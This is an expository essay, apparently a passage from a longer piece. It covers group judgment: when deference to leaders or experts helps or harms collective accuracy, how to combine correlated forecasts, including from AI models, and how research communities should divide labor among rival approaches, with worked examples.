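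Estlund (1994), in *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, raised a more fundamental objection to treating leaders as a threat. He argued that votes may or may not be independent when there is an opinion leader, and that under certain conditions deference can make individuals, and therefore the group, more accurate without making their votes dependent.

This can happen when followers are good at the questions that the leader gets wrong. Suppose the leader is right 80% of the time. The followers' own judgment is right on 55% of the questions that the leader gets right and on 80% of those that the leader gets wrong, or 60% overall. If each follower copies the leader one time in five, their accuracy becomes

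$$0.2+0.8\times0.55=0.64$$

when the leader is right, and

$$0.8\times0.8=0.64$$

when the leader is wrong. The followers have improved from 60% to 64%, and learning whether the leader was right no longer tells us anything about whether they were. Their votes are independent, so a large majority is almost certain to be right, even though they copy more often than the one-sixth threshold allows. That threshold assumed that voters' own judgment was equally good whether or not the leader was right.

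Followers often have the opposite pattern, particularly if the leader trained them or chose what they read. Suppose their own judgment is right on 65% of the questions the leader gets right but only 40% of those the leader gets wrong. If the leader is right 80% of the time, they are still right 60% of the time overall, but the majority of a large group of them will be wrong when the leader is, even if nobody copies anyone's vote. A group with a record of resolved questions can check which pattern it has by looking at the ones its leader got wrong. If the other members' private answers to those questions were right more than half the time, a majority vote among a large number of them could have corrected the leader.

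## Deciding when a member should defer

Members who copy a good leader can become more accurate while their group becomes less so, as in the earlier example of eleven voters. Skipper illustrates this conflict with a game show in *Wise Groups and Humble Persons*. Two teams of 99 answer yes-or-no questions by majority vote after seeing their captain's answer. The captains are right 80% of the time and each other member 60%. The team that defers to its captain is therefore right 80% of the time, while the team that ignores its captain is right about 98%.

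If the captain is right 90% of the time and the other members are each right only 55% of the time, the team does better by deferring to the captain, because it would be right about 86% of the time if it ignored the captain. If the captain is right 80% of the time, a team of this size should defer only if the other members are each right less than about 54% of the time.

### Hazlett's argument against deferring

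Many people would rather follow a proof themselves than take a mathematician's word for the result. The philosopher Allan Hazlett argues in *The Social Value of Non-Deferential Belief* (2016) that this preference is good for society. *Preferring Non-Testimonial Belief is a Social Virtue*, apparently an earlier draft, gives the example of a kidnapper who will free a group of hostages if they solve a hard arithmetic problem. The hostages agree to work separately and compare answers, but one of them, Elinor, finds arithmetic dull and copies her neighbor. Her answer is as likely to be right as her neighbor's, but the group has lost an independent check on its work.

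The draft applies this to elections in four steps.

1. Believing something because another voter said it makes a person's beliefs depend more on that voter's beliefs than working it out would.
2. When voters are competent, elections become less reliable as voters' beliefs depend more on one another.
3. Reliable elections are good for a society, other things being equal.
4. So when voters are competent, beliefs they form for themselves are better for society, other things being equal, than beliefs they take from other voters.

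The first premise needs a better definition of dependence. Hazlett measures it by how much more likely one voter is to believe something if another voter believes it. But accurate people, like the two doctors in the earlier example, tend to agree even when their errors are independent. The premise is more plausible if dependence means that people's errors are correlated when the truth is held fixed, because copying usually makes errors correlated.

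The second premise is true only if deferring leaves voters' competence unchanged. People usually defer because it makes them more competent, and in Skipper's example with the better captain, that gain outweighs the loss of independence. This is consistent with Hazlett's conclusion, which holds only when other things are equal.

The argument is compatible with people learning from one another. Suppose two researchers want to know whether Korean and Malaysian voles understand other voles' behavior, and each studies one species. They could exchange conclusions, or go through all the records together and draw conclusions jointly. Hazlett considers the second way less deferential, even though each researcher still trusts the other's data.

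Hazlett also allows voters to defer to people who don't vote, but this is safe only if voters don't all rely on the same outsider. Skipper imagines 100 voters who are each right 55% of the time. If each pair of voters has its own adviser who is right 90% of the time, following the advisers raises the group's accuracy from about 82% to 99.9%. If everyone followed one such adviser, the group would be right only 90% of the time. Skipper concludes that voters should set testimony aside only when the loss of independence hurts the group more than the gain in individual accuracy helps it.

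People can also avoid deferring and still gain little independence. *Value of Independence between Experts* argues that no purely formal proof can show that more autonomous experts are more reliable, because their reliability depends on how they reason. On this account, autonomy helps when it leads a group to examine a hypothesis from a wider range of critical viewpoints, which may not happen if ten people work alone with the same textbook.

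### Good rules for individuals can be bad for groups

In *The Independence Thesis*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks argue that rational individuals can form irrational groups and that irrational individuals can form rational groups. "Independence" here means that neither kind of rationality guarantees the other. In their model, as in Bala and Goyal's, scientists repeatedly choose which option to test and see their own and their neighbors' results. A method succeeds if the chance of choosing the best option approaches one as testing continues.

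Suppose a scientist usually tests whatever has done best so far, but in round $n$ tests a random option with probability $1/n^k$, where $k$ is the number of people whose results the scientist sees, including their own. Exploring less seems reasonable when others are also supplying evidence. A scientist working alone has $k=1$ and never stops exploring, because the sum $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$ has no limit, so the method succeeds. With one colleague, $k=2$ and the sum $1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots$ is only about 1.6. Each scientist therefore makes fewer than two random tests on average, however long they work, and both may settle on the wrong option.

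For the reverse case, suppose each scientist has a favorite option, tests it with probability $1/n$, and otherwise tests whichever option has done best so far. A scientist working alone may never test the best option adequately. But if every option is someone's favorite and results can spread through the network, everyone eventually finds the best one.

Mayo-Wilson and colleagues also prove that if each scientist's method would succeed no matter who their colleagues are, a group of such scientists will succeed too. The model describes what people test, not what they believe, so a scientist could agree that a rival treatment is probably better and still keep testing their favorite.

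Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, are skeptical of using the thesis to explain real groups as rational despite their irrational members. They suggest treating information cascades as epistemic cooperation instead. On that view, someone who follows their own signal against a long line of earlier choices may not be reasoning badly, because their choice gives useful information to those who choose later.

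### Leaving the thinking to others

Independent judgments are something like a public good, because everyone gains from a reliable group decision whether or not they contributed to it. Each member may therefore prefer to let others do the thinking. *An Epistemic Free-Riding Problem* (List and Pettit, 2003) calls it epistemic free-riding when a member follows the majority instead of contributing their own judgment.

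The comparison with public goods is imperfect. In the standard problem, each person does best by not contributing, whatever the others do. But following the majority improves a member's accuracy only if enough of the others are judging for themselves, so a member who thinks everyone else is following has little reason to join them.

Suppose a large prize committee has many long submissions to read, and its members want it to choose well but don't much care whether they personally vote for the best candidate. Each member is tempted to skip the reading, because one person's effort will hardly matter if the others read carefully and will probably be wasted if they don't. A secret ballot would stop members from copying one another's votes, but List and Pettit warn that it could also make them less careful, because nobody would question their reasons.

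### The case for deferring

Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argues that people should nearly always give their own conviction no more weight than that of anyone else equally well placed to judge. Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good judges and have heard all of each other's reasons, but Adam thinks there is an 80% chance that a tree is an oak and Beatrice thinks there is a 40% chance. An outsider who knew only this would say 60%, and Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should too. Adam can't justify staying nearer to 80% by pointing to his reasons, because his 80% already reflects them.

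When others know more, Lewis recommends moving further towards their view. Someone who has seen an atomic clock learns practically nothing more about the time from a sundial. So on most questions, people should find the relevant experts, believe them if they agree with each other, and have little confidence in any answer if they don't. Anyone who dismisses the experts has to explain why their own judgment would be better. Showing that economists have ideological biases isn't enough, for example, because amateur economists may have the same biases and know less. A person who thinks the experts have missed some evidence should predict what the experts would believe after seeing it, and can test the prediction by showing it to them.

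Lewis's rule of equal weight assumes that a person's errors overlap with the experts' as much as the experts' errors overlap with one another. A hundred equally good experts whose errors correlate at 0.2 are equivalent to 4.8 independent experts. If another person is just as good and makes errors independent of theirs, the most accurate average gives that person a weight of $1/(1+4.8)$, or about 17%, rather than the 1% they would get under equal weight. This is still a small share, and someone who learned the subject from those experts probably shouldn't give their own opinion that much weight.

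In the forum discussion of *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Lewis says that opponents have to defend both the claim that expert groups go badly wrong reasonably often and the claim that a careful outsider can reliably tell when. Even without good evidence for both, it may be worth investigating an idea that the experts reject, because it could lead to an important discovery. Lewis argues that the investigator should go on believing the experts in the meantime.

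A commenter in the same discussion simulated people guessing a cow's weight in turn, each mixing their own observation with the average of the earlier guesses. More deference always made the group's average approach the truth more slowly. Individual guesses were usually most accurate when everyone based about 78% of their guess on the average. If the others deferred less, a person did best by repeating the average. The results are unpublished and depend on the details of the model, but they show how individuals could have a reason to defer more than is good for the group.

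### Deferring to one's own group

When a community holds an unusual view, its members also have to decide whether to trust it more than outsiders do. Philip Trammell's *Ingroup Deference* considers this question for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Members often know how the community came to its view. Trammell argues that they should move towards the view if people in the community started with ordinary beliefs and changed them because of what they learned. If people held the view from the start, or joined because they already found it plausible, members should move away from it, towards what everyone else believes.

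Trammell gives an example in which half the population are skeptics, who start by giving some claim a probability of 1/3, and half are enthusiasts, who start at 1/2. One member, Ana, does some research, which has a 10% chance of justifying raising her probability by 1/6, a 10% chance of justifying lowering it by 1/6, and an 80% chance of being uninformative. She ends up at 1/2.

An outsider can't tell whether Ana is a skeptic who found something or an enthusiast who found nothing. The second is eight times as likely, so the outsider should raise their probability by one ninth of 1/6, or about 2 percentage points. A friend who knows that Ana started as a skeptic should raise theirs by the full 1/6, or about 17 points, while one who knows that she was always an enthusiast should not change theirs.

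Trammell applies this to the community's belief that AI may soon cause very rapid economic growth, and gives it significantly more weight than outsiders' views because many people reached it through research. Trammell gives less weight to the community's favorable view of polyamory, thinking it mostly reflects the kind of people who join. These judgments rely on memory, and members of any group may be too ready to believe that evidence persuaded their side. Trammell advises people to be somewhat more suspicious if they agree with their community on most controversial questions.

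### Acting on one belief and reporting another

People can avoid much of the conflict by keeping two beliefs. They act on their all-things-considered belief, which takes account of what others think, but tell the group their independent impression. In forming that impression, they can still use past statistics about similar cases and allow for their own overconfidence.

In the game show, members of the deferring team can believe their captain's answer but vote for the answer they first thought of. The team is then right 98% of the time instead of 80%, and afterwards everyone can adopt the majority's answer. Similarly, Everett argues in *Peer Disagreement and Two Principles of Rational Belief* that when people disagree with equally good judges, they ought in one sense to suspend belief and in another to keep their original belief.

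Reporting impressions also prevents double counting. Suppose A has evidence that favors a claim by 4 to 1. B has no evidence and repeats A's view without mentioning A. C started with no opinion and has separate evidence that counts against the claim by 8 to 1.

| | C counts two witnesses | C counts A only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence from others | 4 × 4 = 16 to 1 for | 4 to 1 for |
| C's own evidence | 8 to 1 against | 8 to 1 against |
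| C's conclusion | 2 to 1 for (67%) | 2 to 1 against (33%) |

C's mistake changes the conclusion. If C then announces support for the claim, the next person hears three people in favor of it, even though the group's combined evidence is against it.

Partial deference also gives one member's view extra weight. In an example from Lewis, Adam's impression is 80%, while Beatrice's and Charlie's are both 40%. Beatrice moves halfway to Adam and reports 60%. Charlie then averages Adam's 80%, Beatrice's 60% and his own 40%, and gets 60%. This is higher than the 53% average of their original impressions because Adam's view counted one and a half times.

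A commenter on Trammell's essay objects to acting on all-things-considered probabilities. Suppose you think your plan has a 90% chance of earning $1,000, and experts think it has a 10% chance of earning $100. If you trust both views equally and average the probabilities and payoffs separately, you get a 50% chance of $550, worth $275. But the plan is worth $900 on your view and $10 on theirs, which averages $455. The commenter is right that $275 is too low, but the 50% probability is correct and the mistake is in the $550 payoff. If the plan succeeds, your view was probably the correct one, so the average payoff from success is $910, and a 50% chance of that is worth $455.

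### Saying whom one relies on

Nobody has time to form an impression of everything. *The problem of graceful deference*, which TsviBT posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2025, proposes that people keep deferring but say when they do and name their source. If someone says "I think so mainly because Alice does," others can examine Alice's reasons and check that she really holds the view. TsviBT regrets giving long technical reasons in 2016 for working on decision theory, and thinks it would have been better to say that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, was working on it and that it seemed interesting.

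In the comments, Wei Dai objected that people who were going to spend their careers on AI risk could have become experts on such questions first. TsviBT replied that each question could take a career, but agreed that people should often defer less. Naming sources stops listeners from counting the same opinion more than once, but it doesn't add new opinions, so someone still needs to check Alice's opinion.

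People should also say whether they have adopted someone's belief or only agreed to follow their decision. An engineer can build what a manager asks for while thinking that another design is better, and large projects depend on people doing this. Problems arise when people start to believe what they had only assumed for the sake of the work, or feel they must agree with a plan in order to work on it. The engineer can prevent this by telling the manager, "I'm doing it your way, but the other design looks better to me."

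How much to defer also depends on a person's role. A beginner in an established field learns faster by provisionally accepting what teachers say and asking why it is true. Someone who wants to master a subject needs to make their own predictions and find out where they fail. A researcher exploring a strange idea doesn't need to defer much, as long as others don't mistake the exploration for advice. A doctor choosing a patient's treatment should usually defer much more.

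### Problems with keeping two beliefs

People may be unable to separate their own impression from the belief they hold after hearing others. Someone who has heard a respected colleague's answer can't easily work out what they would have thought without it. Writing down an impression beforehand helps with a new question, but not with views that people absorbed during years of training. Their impressions will share some errors even if everyone reports them honestly.

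Novices' impressions may add mostly noise. Suppose ten experts and ten novices make independent errors, and a novice's typical error is three times an expert's. An equal average of all twenty has two and a half times the error variance of the experts' average. If the group weights people by their accuracy instead, including the novices reduces the variance by 10%. Novices should therefore still give their impressions if the organizer knows who they are and can weight them. In an equal vote, abstaining may be better. Hazlett suggests that incompetent voters should defer or abstain, and abstaining avoids counting someone else's opinion twice.

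Reporting only an impression can also mislead. If a doctor suspects that a standard drug is useless but knows that most specialists disagree, a patient who hears only the suspicion may make a bad choice. Lewis thinks the impression is usually more helpful to state publicly, because others can combine it with their own. A commenter preferred stating both the impression and the view that defers to others, and worried that calls for modesty would lead people to state only the second. Stating both takes one more sentence and is safer when the speaker doesn't know how listeners will use the answer.

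### A checklist for one person and one question

1. Find out whether someone else has the authority to decide. If so, you can follow the decision without believing that it is right, but tell them about any serious doubts.
2. Before asking others, write down a probability or an estimate and your main reasons. If you have no evidence, write that down instead of inventing an opinion.
3. Look for people who are likely to know more, and find out how they reached their views. Count people who repeat the same source once.
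4. If you still disagree with them, name a specific advantage you have, such as data they haven't seen. Show it to them if you can. Feeling sure is not an advantage, because they may feel sure too.
5. If you have to act alone, act on your all-things-considered belief.
6. If someone is going to combine your answer with others', give your impression and say how much you know about the subject. If someone is going to act on your answer alone, give your all-things-considered belief. When in doubt, give both and say which is which.
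7. Say whom you are relying on, and whether you checked their reasons or only accepted their conclusion.
8. If many people rely on the same source and nobody seems to have checked it, consider checking it yourself. You may learn little that changes your own decision, but an error you find could improve everyone else's.

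## Combining judgments that share evidence

Five forecasters start from even odds, look at some evidence, and each conclude that an event has a 70% chance of happening. If they all saw the same evidence, the group's answer should also be 70%, since repeating evidence doesn't make it stronger. If each saw separate evidence of equal strength, each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3. Together they multiply the odds by $(7/3)^5$, or about 69, which raises the probability to about 98.6%.

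Nobody could tell from the answers alone which of these two cases applies, and many real groups fall somewhere in between. If each person's 70% came from one piece of evidence that everybody saw and one equally strong piece that nobody else saw, the group has six different pieces. Each multiplies the odds by about 1.53, so the right answer is 92.7%.

Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025), in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, argue that groups should combine evidence instead of probabilities, and count each piece once. In their example, Ahmed has seen 30 heads in 100 tosses of a coin and Beatrice has seen 3 heads in 10. Both expect heads 30% of the time, but if each then saw ten more tails, Ahmed's estimate would drop to 27% and Beatrice's to 15%. Overlapping evidence can also change the group's estimate. If two people each saw 14 heads in 20 tosses, but ten of those tosses, with 8 heads, were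 the same ones, the group has seen 20 heads in 30 tosses, so its estimate should be 67%, although both members say 70%.

### Extremizing

Extremizing means pushing an average probability away from 50%, usually by raising the odds to a power greater than 1. In the first example, a power of 1 leaves the forecast at 70%, a power of 3 gives 92.7% and a power of 5 gives 98.6%. People extremize because an average can't be more extreme than the most extreme forecast in it, even when the forecasters have different reasons for leaning the same way. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) studies forecasters who each hold part of the available information, and finds that someone who knew everything the group knew would probably give a more extreme answer than a standard average.

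The right amount of extremizing depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. Teams of superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, often need little or none because their members are well informed and already work together.

Extremizing too much is dangerous. If the five forecasters had all read the same report, someone who announced 98.6% would expect to be wrong about one time in 70, but would be wrong three times in ten. Overconfident forecasters cause a similar problem. If events that each forecaster puts at 70% happen only 60% of the time, five separate pieces of evidence justify 88%, not 98.6%.

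Extremizing can even move a forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose everyone knows that such events happen 20% of the time, and separate evidence leads each of the five forecasters to raise that estimate to 30%. Combining the evidence gives 79%, since all of it favors the event. Pushing the average away from 50% would turn 30% into 1.4%. The forecast should move away from the probability people started with, which here is 20%.

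A group with enough resolved questions can find the power that works best on some of them and check it on the rest. If forecasts near 95% come true much less than 95% of the time, the power is too high. Trick, Jäkel and Rothkopf (2026), in *Bayesian combination of correlated subjective probability estimates*, found such overconfidence in methods that treat forecasters as independent. A model that allowed for correlation was more accurate on 85 people's probabilities for 180 queries.

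### Weights for correlated sources

When people estimate quantities, a group that knows how their errors are related can calculate the best weights. Let $\Sigma$ be the table of the forecasters' error variances and covariances, and $\mathbf 1$ a column of ones. If everyone's errors average zero, the weights that minimize the variance of the combined error are

$$w=\frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1}{\mathbf 1^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1},$$

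and the variance is then $1/(\mathbf 1^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1)$.

In one example, three equally good forecasters each have an error variance of 1. The errors of the first two correlate at 0.9, and the third's errors are independent of both. Weighting their forecasts equally gives an error variance of $(3+2\times0.9)/9$, or 0.53. The best weights are about 0.26 for each of the first two and 0.49 for the third, which lower the variance to 0.49.

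Someone could get nearly the same result by averaging the first two forecasts, then averaging that result with the third. This gives weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and a variance within 0.001 of the minimum. Choosing these weights requires knowing only that the first two forecasters largely duplicate each other. The method gives a lower variance than equal weights whenever the first two forecasters' errors correlate above about 0.43.

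The best weights can also be negative, as Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues explain in *The forecast combination puzzle*. With two forecasters, one weight is negative when the correlation between their errors exceeds the ratio of the smaller typical error to the larger. Suppose Ana's typical error is 1, Ben's is 2 and their errors correlate at 0.8. The best weights are 4/3 for Ana and −1/3 for Ben, so if Ana says 110 and Ben says 125, the combined estimate is 105. Ben tends to make Ana's mistakes on a larger scale, so when his estimate is above hers, it suggests that hers is also too high. The combined estimate has an error variance of 0.8, compared with 1 for Ana's alone. But if the true correlation is only 0.3, the same weights give an error variance of 1.69.

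### Why a plain average is hard to beat

Weights estimated from past data often do worse than equal weights. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. Claeskens and colleagues explain that the formula for optimal weights treats the weights as known, but estimated weights contain errors. These errors usually add variance to the combined forecast, and can add bias if the weights and the forecasts come from the same data.

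In the example with three forecasters, perfect weights lower the variance only from 0.53 to 0.49, so small mistakes in the weights can cancel the gain. If the errors are normally distributed and the group estimates its weights from past questions, it needs about 24 past questions just to match equal weights. Its error variance averages 0.63 with ten questions and 0.50 with a hundred.

In 2009, the economists Smith and Wallis recommended ignoring the correlations and weighting people only by their past accuracy. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* proposes a compromise that estimates each person's skill but uses the same correlation for every pair. This compromise beat other methods on economic and experimental forecasts when records were short. But neither method would detect that two of the three forecasters were near-duplicates, so it is still worth asking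 people where they got their views.

A large test suggests that it is hard to choose a good method in advance. In *A many-designs study of 516 algorithms*, König-Kersting, Litovsky and colleagues (2026) had 129 research teams submit rules for combining the forecasts of 1,182 people over six months. Some rules significantly beat the mean and median, most clearly in politics and climate. But the only feature that helped predict which rules would do well was the use of past outcomes, and it helped only in politics and climate, not in economics or sports. The teams were also overconfident about their own entries.

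The median needs no record, and a few wild answers can't move it far, but it leaves out much of what an informed minority knows. In *Neutral Pivoting*, Rilling (2024) compared methods on twelve experiments, from guessing the calories in a meal to predicting basketball games. The median's typical error was larger than the mean's in ten experiments, the same in one and smaller in one. A large gap between the mean and the median is a reason to ask people with unusual answers why they gave them, since those people may be careless or better informed.

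### Small panels of good forecasters

A group that has track records for its members can rely on its best members alone. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2014) found in simulations and 90 data sets that panels of five knowledgeable people were very accurate. However, the panels were not much more accurate than the whole crowd, as the discussion of *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best*, a forum post about Metaculus forecasters, points out.

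Correlated error makes small panels more attractive, because the rest of the crowd adds less. If everyone's errors are independent, the best five people out of a hundred beat the average of all hundred only if their typical error is below 22% of everyone else's. If errors correlate at 0.2, the threshold rises to about 75%, and at 0.5 it is 91%. (This assumes that the five correlate with one another as much as other people do.)

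People with the best records may all be good for the same reason, so it can be better to choose members by how much they add to the group's accuracy. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* measured this contribution in 1,233 people's forecasts of almost 200 events. Weighting people by their contribution worked better than weighting them equally or by individual accuracy.

Forecasters' track records can also improve the average of a larger group. *Distilling the wisdom of crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) found that prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, were more accurate in a forecasting tournament than a simple average of forecasts. Teams' forecasts beat the markets once the researchers favored recent forecasts and people with good records, then adjusted the resulting probabilities.

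The main danger is choosing people who were lucky. If the panel is no more accurate than the crowd on questions that weren't used to choose it, the group should go back to using everyone's judgments. Becker and colleagues also found that a good record may not carry over to another subject.

### Asking people to predict others' answers

Without a record, a group can still ask each person what they think the answer is and how they expect others to answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, tried this on questions such as whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly said yes, probably because they knew the city was large and historic. They expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who said no probably knew the capital is Harrisburg, and they expected to be outnumbered.

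The "surprisingly popular" method picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. If it were not, 60% would say yes, and if it were, 90% would. People who know these percentages but are unsure about the capital will predict a share between the two. Philadelphia is not the capital, so 60% say yes, which is less than predicted. "No" therefore gets more votes than predicted, and the method correctly picks it.

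Over 490 questions, the surprisingly popular method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It made 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted a nearly even split. It also helped with art prices. Professionals know that few works sell for more than $30,000, and a vote counts this shared knowledge once for each voter. The average professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular method classed a work as expensive if at least about 25% of the votes did.

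The method works only if a minority knows something the others don't. If people who believe a false rumor also expect to be outnumbered, the method could favor the rumor. A group can check for this by counting how often the method was right when it overruled the majority on questions whose answers are now known. The method may not help groups of AI models. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) found that it did no better than a majority vote among language models, and suggests that the models have less of the systematic bias that the method corrects in people.

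For numerical estimates, Palley and Soll developed a similar correction, called pivoting, in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*. Suppose the true value is 100, but everyone has read a report that suggests 130. Each person also has private evidence, which is right on average, and gives it the same weight as the report. Their answers average 115. When they predict others' answers, they know that everyone has read the report but have to guess at the others' private evidence. They therefore rely on the report even more, and their predictions average 122.5.

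The answers are 7.5 below the predictions, which indicates that the report has pulled the group too high. Palley and Soll's minimal pivot lowers the mean by another 7.5, to 107.5. Rilling's neutral pivot lowers it twice as far, to 100. The correction is not always this accurate, as the table shows for other weights.

| Weight on private evidence | Mean answer | Mean prediction of others' answers | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
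| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 124 | 128.8 | 119.2 | 114.4 |
| 50% | 115 | 122.5 | 107.5 | 100 |
| 80% | 106 | 110.8 | 101.2 | 96.4 |

Rilling proved that, in large crowds that fit this model, moving up to twice the gap never increases the expected squared error. Both pivots beat the mean in all twelve experiments. The typical error for calories fell from 419 to 399 with the minimal pivot and to 382 with the neutral one. For the round of 64 in a basketball tournament, it fell only from 0.434 to 0.431.

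The neutral pivot did badly in crowds of about five, where chance has a large effect on the gap. Palley and Soll found that the minimal pivot worked less well when the quantity was a probability near 0 or 1. An impossible result, such as a negative probability, shows that something has gone wrong. If people repeat their own answers as predictions of everyone else's, the gap is close to zero and pivoting has almost no effect.

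### Merging opinions that have one source

If people say where their views came from, the group can cluster the views by source, average each cluster, and count each average as one opinion. This method doesn't require data from past questions, and the example with three forecasters suggests that it can capture nearly all the benefit of the best weights. It works badly when people in a cluster have substantial evidence of their own, because averaging gives that evidence too little weight. Wide disagreement within a cluster is a sign that its members have such evidence. If supposedly separate clusters keep making the same mistakes, they probably share a source that nobody mentioned.

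An AI model can be such a source. Spiro points out that many people may privately consult the same one, so their answers could share its errors even if they never see one another's. An organizer should ask which models people used. When the forecasters are AI agents, the organizer can control how much evidence they have in common. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that giving each agent different evidence avoids herding and leads to more substantial revisions than giving them all the same evidence.

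### Combining people and AI models

Adding an AI forecast to human ones helps most when the two are about equally accurate and make different mistakes. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that human and AI errors were positively correlated in forecasts of both events and experimental results. In one test on events, the correlation was 0.985. Adjusting the human forecasts for their past errors lowered the mean squared error from 0.514 to 0.154, and adding the AI's forecasts did not lower it further. Some of that correlation may come from outcomes nobody could have predicted.

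*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) had people and 20 language models predict how well new ventures would do. Combining the predictions of the best person and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave a correlation of 0.67 with the outcomes, which was lower than the model's alone. Larger combinations also did worse than that model. The comparison favors the single model over averaging, because the researchers identified the best model only after seeing the results, and someone choosing beforehand might have picked a worse one.

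How well AI forecasts compare with human ones also depends on the human group. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that the average of several models' forecasts had about twice the mean squared error of a human prediction market, whereas an earlier study found that such an average matched a crowd of amateur forecasters. Those amateurs each forecast once, while market traders keep responding to news and to one another.

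For yes-or-no decisions, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, tested a simple rule. A person and an AI decide separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. If people are right with probability $p_H$, the AI is right with probability $p_M$ and all errors are independent, the rule is right with probability

$$p_Hp_M+p_H^2(1-p_M)+p_H(1-p_H)p_M.$$

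If two people are each right 70% of the time, an AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote of the three is right 82.6% of the time. A majority of three such people is right 78.4% of the time. Once the AI is right more than about 84.5% of the time, it does better alone than in a vote with the two people. Correlation between the people's judgments and the AI's lowers that threshold.

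Berger and colleagues applied the rule to six data sets on skin cancer, deepfake videos, criminal rearrest and world events. The rule was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority of three people, and it needed 28–44% fewer human judgments. But it was less accurate than the AI alone in all six data sets, so it is most useful where a person has to approve every decision.

Human judgments are often expensive, so it helps to know when to stop asking for them. *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers* (Kelly, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that starts from an AI model's probabilities and estimates how much another expert's answer would help, given how strongly the experts' answers are correlated. There is little reason to pay for another opinion if it would probably repeat the earlier ones.

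## Dividing researchers among rival approaches

A research community has to decide who should work on what before it has any answers to combine, and it can divide the work badly even if everyone's judgment is sound. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or guess and build models. They all agree that X-rays are more likely to work, so they all use them. The community never finds the structure, because only model-building would have revealed it.

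Kitcher's remedy is a cognitive division of labor, in which a community spreads its researchers across different methods or theories. Some then work on an approach that everyone, including themselves, thinks is less likely to succeed.

### How to split ten researchers

Suppose ten researchers can work on approach A or approach B, and exactly one of the two is sound. They all give A a 70% chance of being the sound one and B a 30% chance. If $n$ people work on the sound approach, they succeed with probability $1-0.5^n$, as if each had a separate 50% chance of solving the problem. With $n$ people on A, the group's chance of success is

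$$0.7\,(1-0.5^{n})+0.3\,(1-0.5^{10-n}).$$

The table also shows what happens if an approach can't succeed at all without a minimum number of people.

| People on A and B | No minimum | At least four needed | At least six needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 and 0 | 0.699 | 0.699 | 0.699 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.849 | 0.699 | 0.699 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.922 | 0.697 | 0.697 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.957 | 0.695 | 0.695 |
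| 6 and 4 | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.689 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.969 | 0.969 | 0 |

Without a minimum, the best split is six and four. The tenth person on A raises the group's chance of success by less than 0.1 percentage points, while the first person on B raises it by 15 points.

The best split depends little on the exact chance that each approach is sound. If A had a 90% chance of being sound, the best split would be seven and three, but six and four would be almost as good (both give about 98%). The split depends much more on how soon extra people stop being useful. If, at the original odds, each person on the sound approach had only a 5% chance of solving the problem, all ten should work on A, because even ten people would leave most of its potential unused. B would be worth trying only with eighteen or more researchers.

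Splitting researchers also helps only if one approach can succeed when the other fails. If both approaches rest on an assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, even the best split succeeds 78% of the time instead of 97%.

A minimum team size can make a small minority useless. If an approach needs at least four people, putting one, two or three on B is slightly worse than putting nobody there. If it needs at least six, the group can't staff both approaches and should put everyone on A. Kitcher reaches similar conclusions with a smoother curve, in which progress starts slowly, speeds up once enough people have joined, and then levels off. The community should divide if fewer than half the researchers are enough to get everything out of either approach, but should all work on the better one if getting everything out of an approach would take all of them.

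Dividing is also less attractive when a community gains a lot by committing early. Kitcher considers two theories, one of which is true, with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$. If everyone commits to the likelier theory, the community gains $u_1$ if it is true and loses the same amount if it is false. If the community divides, the true theory overcomes its current problems with probability $p$, which settles the question and is worth a smaller amount, $u_2$. Dividing is better when

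$$p\,u_2>(q_1-q_2)\,u_1.$$

Suppose $u_1$ is 1, settling the question by dividing is worth 0.75, and dividing has an 80% chance of settling it. Dividing is then worth 0.6. Committing is worth 0.4 if the favorite has a 70% chance of being true, but 0.8 if it has a 90% chance. This calculation assumes that a false theory never overcomes its problems, which makes dividing look somewhat better than it is.

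### Working on a theory without believing it

All ten researchers in the example think A is probably sound, including the four who work on B. Those four believe A but pursue B, meaning that they do research to test, apply or develop B. A community can therefore divide its work among rival theories without anyone having to disagree, or pretend to disagree, about which is probably sound.

Kitcher doubts that this distinction removes the conflict between what is rational for a person and what is good for the group. Someone who only wants to hold true beliefs should work on the likelier theory as well as believe it, since research based on a false theory tends to produce more false beliefs. Working on the less likely theory makes sense for someone who cares what the whole community eventually learns, and who knows that enough colleagues are already working on the likelier one.

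The number of people working on an approach is therefore a poor guide to what they think of it. A six-to-four split between approaches A and B could come from a community where everyone is 70% confident in A, or from one where six people are sure of A and four are sure of B. An outsider who wants to know what researchers believe should ask them for probabilities.

### What could produce a good split

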